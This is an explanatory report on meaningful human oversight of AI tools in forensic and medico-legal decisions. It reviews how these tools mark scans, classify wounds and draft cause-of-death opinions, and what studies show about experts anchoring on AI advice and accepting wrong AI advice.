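# Meaningful human oversight of AI in forensic and medico-legal decisions

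## Medico-legal decisions and the AI tools that inform them

A medico-legal decision is a medical finding made for a legal purpose, such as a cause of death or an opinion on how an injury arose. Doctors make most of these findings, though in some places an elected official without medical training makes the final ruling on a death. Police, prosecutors, courts, insurers and families then act on them. To inform these findings, artificial intelligence (AI) software can now mark suspected bleeding on scans of dead bodies, classify gunshot wounds in photographs as entry or exit wounds, estimate age from dental X-rays, and turn a case file into a summary or a draft opinion on the cause of death.

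A named person is still responsible for the result. Human oversight means the arrangements that let that person understand, check or reject an AI output, or stop its use. In a mortuary, this might mean that a pathologist can open the original scan, remove the software's mark from the report and take the software out of use if it keeps making mistakes.

### Who decides what

Who is responsible for a death finding varies by country and, within the United States, can vary by county. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the American roles in *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025).

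A forensic pathologist is a doctor trained in pathology and then in investigating sudden, unexpected or violent deaths, and usually performs the autopsy. A medical examiner is a physician, typically appointed, who oversees death investigations in a jurisdiction and determines the cause and manner of death. Many medical examiners are forensic pathologists, but the office does not require it. A coroner is an elected or appointed official who oversees death investigations, usually for a single county, and certifies cause and manner, according to a standard vocabulary for the field summarised by the National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME). Medicolegal death investigators go to the scene, photograph the body and gather the medical history that the pathologist will rely on.

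Coroners do not have to be doctors. In Nebraska the elected county attorney is also the coroner, and in 48 of California's 58 counties the sheriff is. An Alabama coroner told the National Academies' committee that funeral directors hold about 30 percent of the coroner posts in her state. According to the National Academies, medical examiner and coroner offices had the full-time equivalent of 890 forensic pathologists in 2018, compared with 2,210 coroners who were not physicians. The official who certifies a death may be unable to read a scan that AI software has marked. In that case, any meaningful check has to come from someone else earlier in the process.

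When the person is alive, an examining clinician does the work. This is a doctor or nurse who records injuries after an alleged assault or a complaint of ill-treatment, and who may later give an opinion on how they arose. Judges and juries then hear the medical witness and decide guilt and liability for themselves. A death certificate does not bind the parties, and any of them can contest it.

### Findings, interpretations and legal conclusions

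A finding is something an examiner observed or measured. An interpretation explains what the findings mean, and a legal conclusion assigns legal responsibility. Deland Weyrauch, a deputy medical examiner in Montana, presented the National Academies with a case that shows how widely the three can differ.

A 24-year-old man died after two and a half days in a tribal prison. The autopsy showed no obvious disease or injury, but Weyrauch saw casts of myoglobin, a muscle protein, in the kidneys under the microscope. From this finding he inferred rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases potassium into the blood and can stop the heart. This interpretation gave him only the mechanism of death, meaning the way the body stopped working. He still needed the cause, the disease or injury that led to the death, and rhabdomyolysis has dozens of possible origins, from crush injury to snake venom.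 Physical restraint is one of them, so Weyrauch obtained the prison's video, which showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair. Toxicology found two antipsychotic drugs in his system. Weyrauch certified the cause of death as complications of intoxication with those drugs and methamphetamine.

Weyrauch still had to settle the manner of death, which classifies how the death came about. Most US systems use five categories: natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined. The ambulance crew had noted that the man said he had swallowed all four bottles of his medication and that this was his first suicide attempt. Weyrauch certified suicide based on that record, since he could not have determined it from the body. Even the cause of death left some room for argument, because rhabdomyolysis typically follows severe muscle damage, of which there was no evidence here, and the same drugs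 can kill by sedation and asphyxia.

"Homicide" on a death certificate means that another person's volitional act led to the death, not that the death was murder, which only a court can find. George Floyd's death under restraint by Minneapolis police in 2020 led to both findings. The county medical examiner certified it as a homicide. At the trial, a former chief medical examiner of Maryland testified for the defence and attributed the death to heart disease, drug use and other factors, but the jury convicted the officer of murder. Floyd's body showed no neck injury and no petechiae, the pinpoint bleeds that can accompany asphyxia. Connecticut's chief medical examiner told the committee that, on the autopsy alone, heart disease or drug intoxication could explain the death. An AI tool with access only to images of the body would have lacked the most important evidence.

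### What the tools produce, and what a reviewer needs to see

AI tools for this work differ more in what they give the reviewer than in their internal design. Their outputs are of five types: a mark on an image, a classification, a number, a summary and a drafted opinion. *The application of artificial intelligence in forensic pathology* (Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 18 studies, includes many forensic examples of the first three.

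Zimmerman and colleagues trained networks to outline wounds in forensic photographs and to name the type of wound. The best models reached a mean "intersection over union" of 48.6 percent, which is the area shared by the software's and the expert's outlines divided by the total area that either covers. For stab wounds, the models classified 93 percent of pixels correctly. They did badly on bruises beneath the skin and abrasions, and classified them as background in 31 percent of cases. To check the software's marks, a reviewer needs to see the original image at full resolution, with the overlay switched off, and to search the areas the software left blank. For a scan, that means every slice, because a reviewer who sees only the marked slices can catch a false mark but not a missed bruise or bleed.

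Some AI tools assign evidence to a class. For example, Cheng and colleagues built a model that labels gunshot wounds as entry or exit, and it labeled 88 percent of test photographs correctly. The reviewer needs the photograph, the error rate for each label, and the list of labels the software can assign, because a model with only these two will classify even a stab wound as entry or exit.

The reviewer also needs to know how common the condition is among the bodies examined. Zeng and colleagues tested a system that diagnoses fatal hypothermia on post-mortem CT, a computed tomography scan of a dead body made before or instead of dissection. It identified 94.8 percent of the hypothermia deaths and correctly ruled out hypothermia in 74.1 percent of the others, results comparable to those of human experts. If a mortuary scanned 1,000 bodies, 50 of them hypothermia deaths, a system with those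 rates would flag 47 of the 50 and 246 of the other 950. Only about one flag in six would be correct.

Some tools produce a number, such as an estimate of age or of time since death. Mohammad and colleagues' network estimated age from panoramic dental X-rays of Malaysian children, and its estimates were slightly low on average, by 0.03 years for girls and 0.05 for boys. These averages show only whether the estimates lean one way, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. When a court wants to know whether someone has passed an age threshold, the reviewer needs the range around the individual estimate, the image it came from, and some reason to think that the person resembles the population the model was trained on.

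A large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, can condense a long file into a page. In a clinical example, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both since superseded, on summarising 100 emergency visits at a San Francisco hospital. It checked each section of the summaries for inaccurate statements and for "hallucinations", meaning content that the model had invented. A forensic file may also contain police statements, custody logs and toxicology reports that contradict one another. To check a summary of such a file, the reviewer needs a list of the documents the model was given and a link from each statement to its source page. The links expose invented content but not omissions. If a summary of Weyrauch's file had left out the ambulance crew's note,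 the manner of death could have been wrongly determined even if every sentence in the summary was accurate.

Some AI tools draft the opinion itself, including the cause of death. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?* reports a test of several models on real forensic cases. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights, did best on the quality of its inferences. A smaller version, which an institute can run on its own machines without sending case data outside, matched GPT-4 on the accuracy of its conclusions. The paper concludes that expert human oversight is still necessary. The models' reasoning and conclusions were scored separately, and a reviewer has to check both, since a draft can reach the right cause through bad reasoning. The reviewer needs the underlying evidence, the steps from finding to cause, and the alternatives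 that the draft ruled out, with the reasons. Checking these is most of the work of forming the opinion, which limits how much time a draft can save without weakening the review.

### How mature the tools are

The most recent survey is *Autopsy Pathology's Paradigm Shift* (2026), by Miziara and Miziara, two specialists in legal medicine at the University of São Paulo. They searched four databases for work from 2000 to June 2026, read 392 publications in full and placed each technology in one of five grades: established, advanced validation, early validation, proof of concept or experimental.

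Post-mortem CT gets the top grade. Researchers have compared it prospectively with autopsy, and forensic institutes have used it for more than two decades. It is good at detecting fractures, firearm injuries, bleeding inside the skull and foreign bodies, but weak on myocarditis, early heart attacks, sepsis and poisoning, which still require tissue examination or toxicology. AI that reads these scans or tissue slides is two grades lower, at early validation. Most of the AI studies are retrospective and use small datasets from a single centre, and few teams have tested their software on cases from elsewhere. The table of grades does not include language models that summarise files or draft opinions.

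Trust in a scan can easily extend to the software that reads it, even when the evidence for the software is thin. In one of the better-known studies, Zirn and colleagues trained and tested a detector of fatal brain haemorrhage on 81 scans, 36 with haemorrhage and 45 without. They trained on four-fifths of the scans and tested on the remaining fifth, about 16 scans, repeating the process until every scan had been used for testing. The best network scored 94 percent. But every test scan came from the same collection as the training scans, and the network had to separate fatal haemorrhages from controls, which is easier than assessing the cases that arrive at a mortuary in a morning.

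Many forensic algorithms were also first developed for clinical use. Miziara and Miziara warn that decomposition, gas, shifted blood and altered tissue density make a dead body look unlike anything in a clinical dataset, so good results on patients cannot be assumed to carry over. They call for separate forensic validation on authentic post-mortem cases under real casework conditions.

These judgements also have limits. The São Paulo grades are qualitative, and the two authors used no formal instrument to assess risk of bias. Orsini and colleagues did not use a quality assessment framework either. They report accuracy of 88 to 98 percent for classifying gunshot wounds, but the 98 percent comes from a study of shooting distance that used 204 photographs of piglet carcasses. Both reviews describe the software as support for an expert, and neither argues for letting it decide alone.

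Some institutions may not be ready for AI tools. In 2018, the latest year with public data, only about 43 percent of US medical examiner and coroner offices had a computerised system for managing case information. An office without one will struggle to record which version of a tool produced which output.

### Why errors are harder to expose than in a hospital

When a hospital patient is misdiagnosed, the error often becomes apparent as the treatment fails, new symptoms appear, and someone orders another scan. Van Den Bogaert, Alders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining, exploring the sources and expressing post-mortem diagnostic uncertainty* that pathologists avoid one uncertainty clinicians face, the unpredictable course of the disease. But because the disease no longer progresses after death, its course cannot reveal a mistake made by a pathologist or by software.

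Dissection also alters the body and limits what a second examiner can reassess. Burial makes a new examination difficult, and cremation makes it impossible. Scans, photographs and tissue slides survive, so an AI tool's mark on a CT image may be one of the easier outputs to re-examine years later. If nobody took a blood sample, however, examiners cannot later establish a fatal poisoning.

The correct answer can also be hard to establish. An autopsy gives a solid reference for a skull fracture, but for many causes of death, and for manner of death generally, the reference is another expert's opinion. The National Academies describe determinations of cause and manner as informed expert opinion and concede that pathologists' error rate is hard to determine, because in some cases no ground truth is available. Van Den Bogaert and colleagues note that the standard international death certificate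 offers no systematic way to express doubt, and they have proposed an eight-category scale of certainty for autopsy reports to compensate. A developer who trains a model on death certificates is therefore using both confident and doubtful answers, with little to distinguish them.

Some of those answers are no longer accepted. "Excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation, was the stated cause in more than one in six of 289 non-shooting deaths in Texas police custody between 2005 and 2017, according to an *Austin-American Statesman* investigation. The National Association of Medical Examiners (NAME) no longer endorses the term. A model trained on those files could reproduce the diagnosis and score well for doing so if the test cases came from the same years.

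In forensic work, errors tend to surface through litigation. Angelo Quinto died in 2020 after police in Antioch, California, knelt on him for nearly five minutes, and the first autopsy attributed his death to excited delirium syndrome. His family commissioned a second autopsy. According to their lawyer, when the original pathologist was confronted with it under questioning, he agreed that weight on Quinto's back may have played a role and said that in retrospect he would have included positional asphyxiation. The correction depended on a family with a lawyer and the will to pursue the case, and many of the dead have no such family.

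An uncontested mistake can send someone to prison or keep a case from reaching a prosecutor. Law360's *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence* argues that criminal courts should exclude the manner of death from evidence, and cites a defendant who received a life sentence. It is an advocate's piece and its remedy is contentious, but the concern is fair because a jury may well hear "homicide" from a medical witness as a verdict.

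### Automation bias, its two errors, and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it oneself. For example, a pathologist near the end of a long list might open a head scan that the software has labelled clear, glance at the middle slices and sign without reading the scan properly, though she may be able to do so.

Two kinds of error can follow. Garland and colleagues trained a network on head scans from 50 deaths, and its weaknesses show how each error could realistically occur. The network had trouble telling congested blood vessels from head injury. If the software marks such vessels as an injury and the pathologist reports trauma, she has made a commission error by following an incorrect AI output. The network also had difficulty recognising subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding over the surface of the brain. If the software doesn't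 mark the blood and she misses it as a result, she has made an omission error. In a suspected assault, the commission error could help make someone a suspect, while the omission error could help clear a person already suspected.

Anchoring, the pull towards the first value or opinion one sees, can affect even an examiner who checks the software's output. Suppose software puts the time since death at ten hours. The pathologist's own measurements suggest sixteen, and she settles on twelve. She has done her own work and reached a different estimate, but the software's figure has still shifted her answer, perhaps far enough to break an alibi. A detective's theory of the case can have the same effect. To counter that, forensic scientists have developed linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner assesses the physical evidence before learning the potentially biasing context. AI output could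 also be withheld until the examiner has recorded a first finding.

Oversight is meaningful when the person who performs it has the competence, evidence, time, independence and authority to reach a different result from the AI's. A lay coroner who countersigns an AI-drafted cause of death has the authority but usually lacks the competence, while a junior pathologist may be competent enough to see the error but lack the authority to hold up the report. People also bring their own biases to these decisions, and the National Academies mention AI decision support among the suggested remedies for cognitive bias in death investigation. Whether this support removes more error than it introduces depends on how experts respond to its advice.

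## How AI advice changes expert judgement

Researchers study how AI advice affects experts by comparing the same person's answers with and without it, or by giving one group sound advice and another flawed advice. In most of these experiments, the advice raises average accuracy. It also leads some experts to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, which is the mistake that human oversight is supposed to prevent.

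The evidence comes from clinical medicine, from studies of pathologists looking at tumours, radiologists reading scans, and physicians answering questions or working through written cases. None of them was making a medico-legal decision, so the results apply to forensic work only by inference.

### Measuring a change of mind

The simplest measure is the overturned-correct rate, the share of cases in which an expert who was right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. These wrong answers are commission errors, and the rate depends heavily on which cases are included in the total.

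That count suits answers that are plainly right or wrong. For a number, such as an age or a time since death, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that a person died 24 hours ago, the software estimates 48 hours, and she settles on 36. Her weight of advice is (36 − 24) / (48 − 24), or 0.5, because she moved halfway to the software's estimate. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had adopted its figure. It can also fall outside that range. If she distrusted the software so much that she lowered her estimate to 20 hours, the weight would be about −0.17. If the software had also estimated 24 hours, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

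Averaging one's own estimate with someone else's is often sensible. If an expert estimates that a person died 24 hours ago, the AI suggests 48, and she settles on 36, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The advice has halved her error if the person died 48 hours ago, but has added a 12-hour error if her first estimate was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the rational weight at about 0.5 when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. People usually give advice less weight than that, about 0.3 on average. It is more worrying when an expert gives bad advice almost as much weight as good advice.

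Two more measures separate useful reliance from harmful reliance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, take them from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Adoption of correct advice (RAIR, short for "relative AI reliance"): of the cases where the expert was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the expert changed to the right answer.
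- Resistance to incorrect advice (RSR, short for "relative self-reliance"): of the cases where the expert was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the expert kept the right answer.

A reviewer who copied every output would score 100 percent on RAIR and zero on RSR, and one who ignored every output would score the reverse. Neither measure includes cases where the expert and the AI are both wrong, and these cases matter a good deal.

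### Anchoring on a number

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later they estimated again, this time with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues used a working cell detector, so its errors were ones that real software had made. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and had substantial error rates on the rest, partly because those images came from collections unlike the one it was trained on. In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers decide where the errors fall, but it may produce errors that real software would not make.

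With the AI's help, the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, about 7 percent, an expert whose unaided estimate was correct followed the AI's advice to an incorrect one. Correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong estimate in only 29 assessments.

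The average error fell even though the advice did more harm than good at the threshold. This can happen because every small move towards the truth reduces the average error, but only moves that cross the threshold change a classification. The same applies to forensic age estimates when a court needs to know whether someone has turned 18. Software could make a laboratory's estimates more accurate on average and still lead it to misclassify more people as adults or minors.

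Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The average error in the overturned assessments was higher with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance.

The researchers measured anchoring with a version of the weight of advice bounded between 0 and 1. The average was 0.51, so the experts gave the software's estimate about as much weight as their own earlier one. The average was significantly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). When the software was further from the truth than the expert had been, the experts moved less towards its estimate, but they still moved. That is better evidence of anchoring than the 0.51 average, which could reflect sensible averaging of the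 two estimates.

However, no group in the experiment made both sets of estimates without AI. Tumour cell percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may well give a different number. Some of the 38 reversals could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Software that produces text can also show its sources, which should make its answers easier to check. Chanda and colleagues built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question from the passages it finds, and lists those passages. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to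 change their own.

With AI advice, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent; 37 of them improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they adopted the advice in 64.3 percent of cases (relative AI reliance, RAIR). When their first answer was right and the advice was incorrect, they kept their answer in 64.6 percent of cases (relative self-reliance, RSR).

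The second figure combines two very different results. When physicians' first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) if they judged none of CORA's citations supportive, but in 8 of 23 (34.8 percent) if they thought at least one supported the wrong answer. Perceived support helped when CORA was right, because physicians adopted its advice 76.9 percent of the time when they judged a citation supportive, compared with 34 percent when they did not.

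Chanda and colleagues describe this as resistance falling from 92 to 34.8 percent, but they compared two different sets of decisions, not the same decisions before and after a citation appeared. They also did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch, in which case the citation would not have caused the switch. The samples are also small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 34.8 percent figure runs from 17 to 53 percent.

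Even so, these physicians had just done the checking that citations are meant to prompt. They had read and rated the passages, with a reminder at every rating to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that established the answer from those that only concerned the right disease and drug. The same could happen with a summary of a death file in which every statement links to a page. The reviewer has to check whether the page proves the statement, since a page on the same subject will look reassuring whether or not it does.

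### Errors planted at random

Neither experiment controlled when the AI would be wrong. Software tends to fail on hard cases, where experts may change their minds anyway. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that avoided this problem by deliberately putting errors in the AI's advice.

In one trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received then graded the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

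The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5 and 76.1 percent. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

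Because physicians were randomly assigned to see the errors or not, the trial gives stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of easy and hard cases. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can show how much errors in the advice worsened the physicians' judgements, but not whether the physicians would have done better without the advice.

### The same 12 harms as 0.2, 10 or 35 percent

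Some published rates of harm are far lower. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, software that reads slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the software's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of them began with the prediction. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings.

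Guo and colleagues report strict harm in 12 pairs, or 0.2 percent. In each of these, the pathologist was right without the software but gave the software's wrong answer when using it. All 12 therefore fall within the 120 assisted readings in which the software was wrong, and the rate of harm among those readings is 10 percent.

Even 120 is too large a denominator for judging resistance, because in most of those readings the pathologist had no right answer to lose. The published counts can fill in the whole picture:

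| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist right without AI | 4,347 readings, of which 20 wrong with AI | 34 readings, of which 12 wrong with AI |
| Pathologist wrong without AI | 797 readings, of which 473 right with AI | 86 readings, of which 4 right with AI |

The pathologists were right alone in 34 of the 120 and lost the right answer in 12 of those 34, or 35 percent. Their resistance to incorrect advice (RSR) was therefore 65 percent, almost exactly the figure for the physicians who used CORA. Yet the harm per case was about ten times as high with CORA. The arithmetic behind this is simple:

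harm per case = share of outputs that are wrong × share of those where the expert is right alone × (1 − RSR)

CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions (12.5 percent). On their own, the physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52 percent), but they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers (35 percent) after seeing CORA's advice. They therefore gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 2.3 percent of all decisions. For the lung software, the corresponding percentages were 2.3, 28 and 35, which multiply to 0.2 percent of all decisions. The experts gave up right answers at the same rate in both experiments. The overall rates differ because CORA was wrong more often, and because the physicians more often had a right answer to lose when it was.

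The 7 percent that Rosbach and colleagues report is also a share of all assessments, and their detector performed poorly on about half of the images. So these headline rates depend at least as much on the software as on the people using it. A mortuary that took 0.2 percent as a forecast would be assuming that its software will be wrong as rarely on its own cases as PulmoFoundation was in the trial. If its software were wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and its pathologists were right alone in 50 of those but abandoned 35 percent of these correct judgements after seeing the software's advice, about 18 cases in every 1,000 would go from right to wrong.

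The 35 percent figure also calls for some caution. Each of the eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 wrong outputs come from only 15 cases. The two readings were weeks apart, and half of the pathologists saw the AI version first, so a "lost" answer means a difference between two sittings. As a rough check, the table shows that when the software was right, pathologists who had been right alone got the case wrong with AI in only 0.5 percent of readings. Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the jump from 0.5 to 35 percent by itself, although the 15 cases were probably harder than most.

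For oversight, the 86 readings in which the pathologist and the software were both wrong may be more troubling than the 12 harms, because even a pathologist who never deferred to the software could not catch an error she would have made herself. Pathologists working alone were right in 83 percent of readings across the whole trial, but in only 28 percent on the cases where the software failed. A hospital would therefore be badly mistaken to infer from the 83 percent figure that its pathologists would catch about four in five software errors.

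Guo and colleagues report that pathologists adopted the wrong label in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5 percent) where the software was wrong. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the software, so the figure combines the software's influence with mistakes that the pathologist and the software made independently. Better interface design might reduce the influence, but shared mistakes call for different evidence, such as another test or a colleague with different expertise.

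A colleague who has seen the same AI output is a weaker check than one who has not. Agreement among the eight pathologists, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.55 without the software to 0.76 with it, mostly because they converged on correct diagnoses. But if two pathologists sign a report after reading the same AI prediction, a court could easily mistake their agreement for two independent opinions.

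### The case for following the software more

In the lung trial, however, accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent with AI advice, and all eight pathologists improved. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among the four junior pathologists and by 4.4 among the four senior ones. Median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds. Pathologists went from wrong to right about 15 times as often as they went from right to wrong.

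Distrust of the software also led to more errors than trust in it. In 324 readings, the pathologist was wrong alone and still wrong when shown the software's correct answer, 27 times the number of strict harms. The software alone was right in 97.7 percent of readings, a higher rate than pathologists achieved when using it. Physicians who used CORA were also less accurate than CORA alone, at 82.6 percent against 87.5 percent. If only the number of right answers mattered, the experts in these two experiments should have deferred more.

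That conclusion holds only where the software is known to be better than the expert on the cases at hand. Researchers in the trials could check this afterwards because they had reference diagnoses. The tumour-cell experiment shows how quickly a detector can lose its advantage on images from a new source, and forensic software is often developed from clinical data that look quite unlike images of a decomposing body. If a pathologist learned to defer to software in a setting where it was 98 percent accurate, that habit would be dangerous in a setting where nobody has measured its accuracy.

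General suspicion is a poor form of oversight. Telling experts to doubt every output might help them reject incorrect advice (raising RSR) but also lead them to reject correct advice (lowering RAIR). With accurate software, the second effect could easily outweigh the first. A remedy should be judged by both measures, because the aim is for experts to doubt the outputs that are wrong and accept those that are correct.

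### Whether the remedies work

All 44 physicians in the trial with planted errors had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Because every participant had the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that completing such a course does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors.

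Experience in the field seems to offer some protection against over-reliance on AI. In the tumour-cell experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). But Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may also reject sound advice.

An explanation should let a reviewer find the flaw in an argument, but it can also make a bad answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked them to diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now well behind current models, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step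 argument for one diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues compared how three forms of AI advice affected physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Advice with a step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI. A single diagnosis raised it by 5 points and a list of diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

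Their figures on wrong advice support only part of that. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument gave the same wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis did so 25 or 31 percent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. So the argument made radiologists no better at rejecting wrong advice than a single diagnosis did. Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often, giving the model's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

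The advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it argued step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right in 65 percent. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage, but this removed the cases where format could have mattered most. The radiologists also did not record an answer before seeing the advice, so some of those who matched a wrong diagnosis would have reached it alone.

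Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete and so discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth, even though listing alternatives looks like good practice. An AI-drafted opinion that ranks five possible causes of death could have the same effect. A list that gives the evidence for and against each cause may work better, but the experiment did not test one.

Other visual aids carry a similar risk. Chanda and colleagues cite experiments in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the software, made radiologists defer faster to its diagnoses, whether correct or incorrect. They also cite research in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers included citations, even ones the researchers had picked at random. Those participants were not experts and only said how much they trusted the answers, so the finding may not hold for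 physicians making decisions.

If software flagged its doubtful outputs, a reviewer could concentrate on those. The lung trial gives some reason to expect this to work. Guo and colleagues divided the cases into three groups by the software's confidence, and all 15 wrong predictions fell among the 242 cases in the low group. The pathologists did not see the confidence values during the trial, so nobody knows whether they would have used them well. The average confidence in the low group was still 89 percent, which many readers would find reassuring, and 227 of the 242 predictions were correct.

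Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy for automation bias with 72 physicians who had completed AI training. Each physician evaluated six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, one group also saw the model's baseline accuracy and a colour showing how confident to be in each recommendation. The other group saw only the recommendations. Because the accuracy figure and the colours were tested together, the trial cannot separate their effects. This matters for forensic use because a laboratory may have no accuracy figure for its own cases, and the colours would be only as reliable as the data behind them.

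An expert's confidence after seeing AI advice is poor evidence of independent judgement. In the tumour-cell experiment, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when experts used the AI, and those who felt more confident with it also relied on it more. In the lung trial, average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. Accuracy rose too, so the extra confidence was partly deserved. But if a pathologist testifies that she was sure of her conclusion, her certainty may come from the software having agreed with her.

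*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when they first saw an explanation from a language model.

There is also an argument for showing experts the AI's advice before they form their own judgement. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic decision support in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when seen before they formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. This is compatible with the findings that favour the reverse order, because people who have not yet settled on an answer are easier to influence, and whether this helps depends on whether the advice is right. Early advice will tend to raise RAIR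 and lower RSR.

In medico-legal decisions, an independent first finding, which the expert records before seeing the AI output, also lets others see what the software changed. Without it, nobody can later tell whether a pathologist agreed with the software or gave in to it. However, a first finding does not prevent experts from giving in. The physicians who used CORA had all committed to an answer before they saw its advice, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted.

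### What carries over to forensic experts

The general pattern is likely to carry over to forensic pathology. It appeared in work with images, text, numbers and diagnoses, and among people with long experience. Forensic pathologists do much of the same work, looking at tissue and scans and reasoning from a file, and their training gives no obvious reason to expect them to be unaffected. The benefits should also carry over, at least where the software has proved accurate on comparable bodies.

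The percentages should not be expected to hold in other settings, because two of the three terms in the formula for harm per case depend on the software and the case mix. The third term, resistance to incorrect advice, is based on only 48 decisions in one experiment and 34 in the other.

The work in these experiments was also faster than an autopsy. Pathologists in the lung trial spent about a minute and a half per case, and the physicians shown planted errors had an average of 12 and a half minutes. An autopsy brings in evidence that can contradict the software, such as toxicology or the scene. The extra time and evidence could make wrong advice easier to reject. But forensic examiners also hear police accounts, which have their own biasing effect, and an AI output that fits the police account may be harder to reject than either would be alone. These experiments did not test the two together.

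These results also provide little evidence about omission errors, because participants received an answer for every case and could accept or reject it. The 35 percent loss from wrong answers can't be used to estimate how many bleeds a pathologist would miss on a scan when the AI failed to mark them.

Scoring is the hardest part to apply to forensic decisions. To calculate RSR, someone must know when the expert was right and the AI was wrong, but for manner of death, the only reference is often another expert's opinion. If a pathologist changes her answer after reading the software's draft, a reviewer can see the change in the record but can't tell from it whether she was right to make it.

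Finally, the participants were almost all medically trained, while many of the officials who certify deaths in the United States are not. According to the Columbia article, a physician uses an AI's explanation to check her own thinking, but a layperson or a less experienced clinician is more likely to let the explanation replace it. A lay coroner given an AI-drafted cause of death is in the second group, and often has no initial finding of her own to defend.

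## Finding out which rules cover a forensic AI tool

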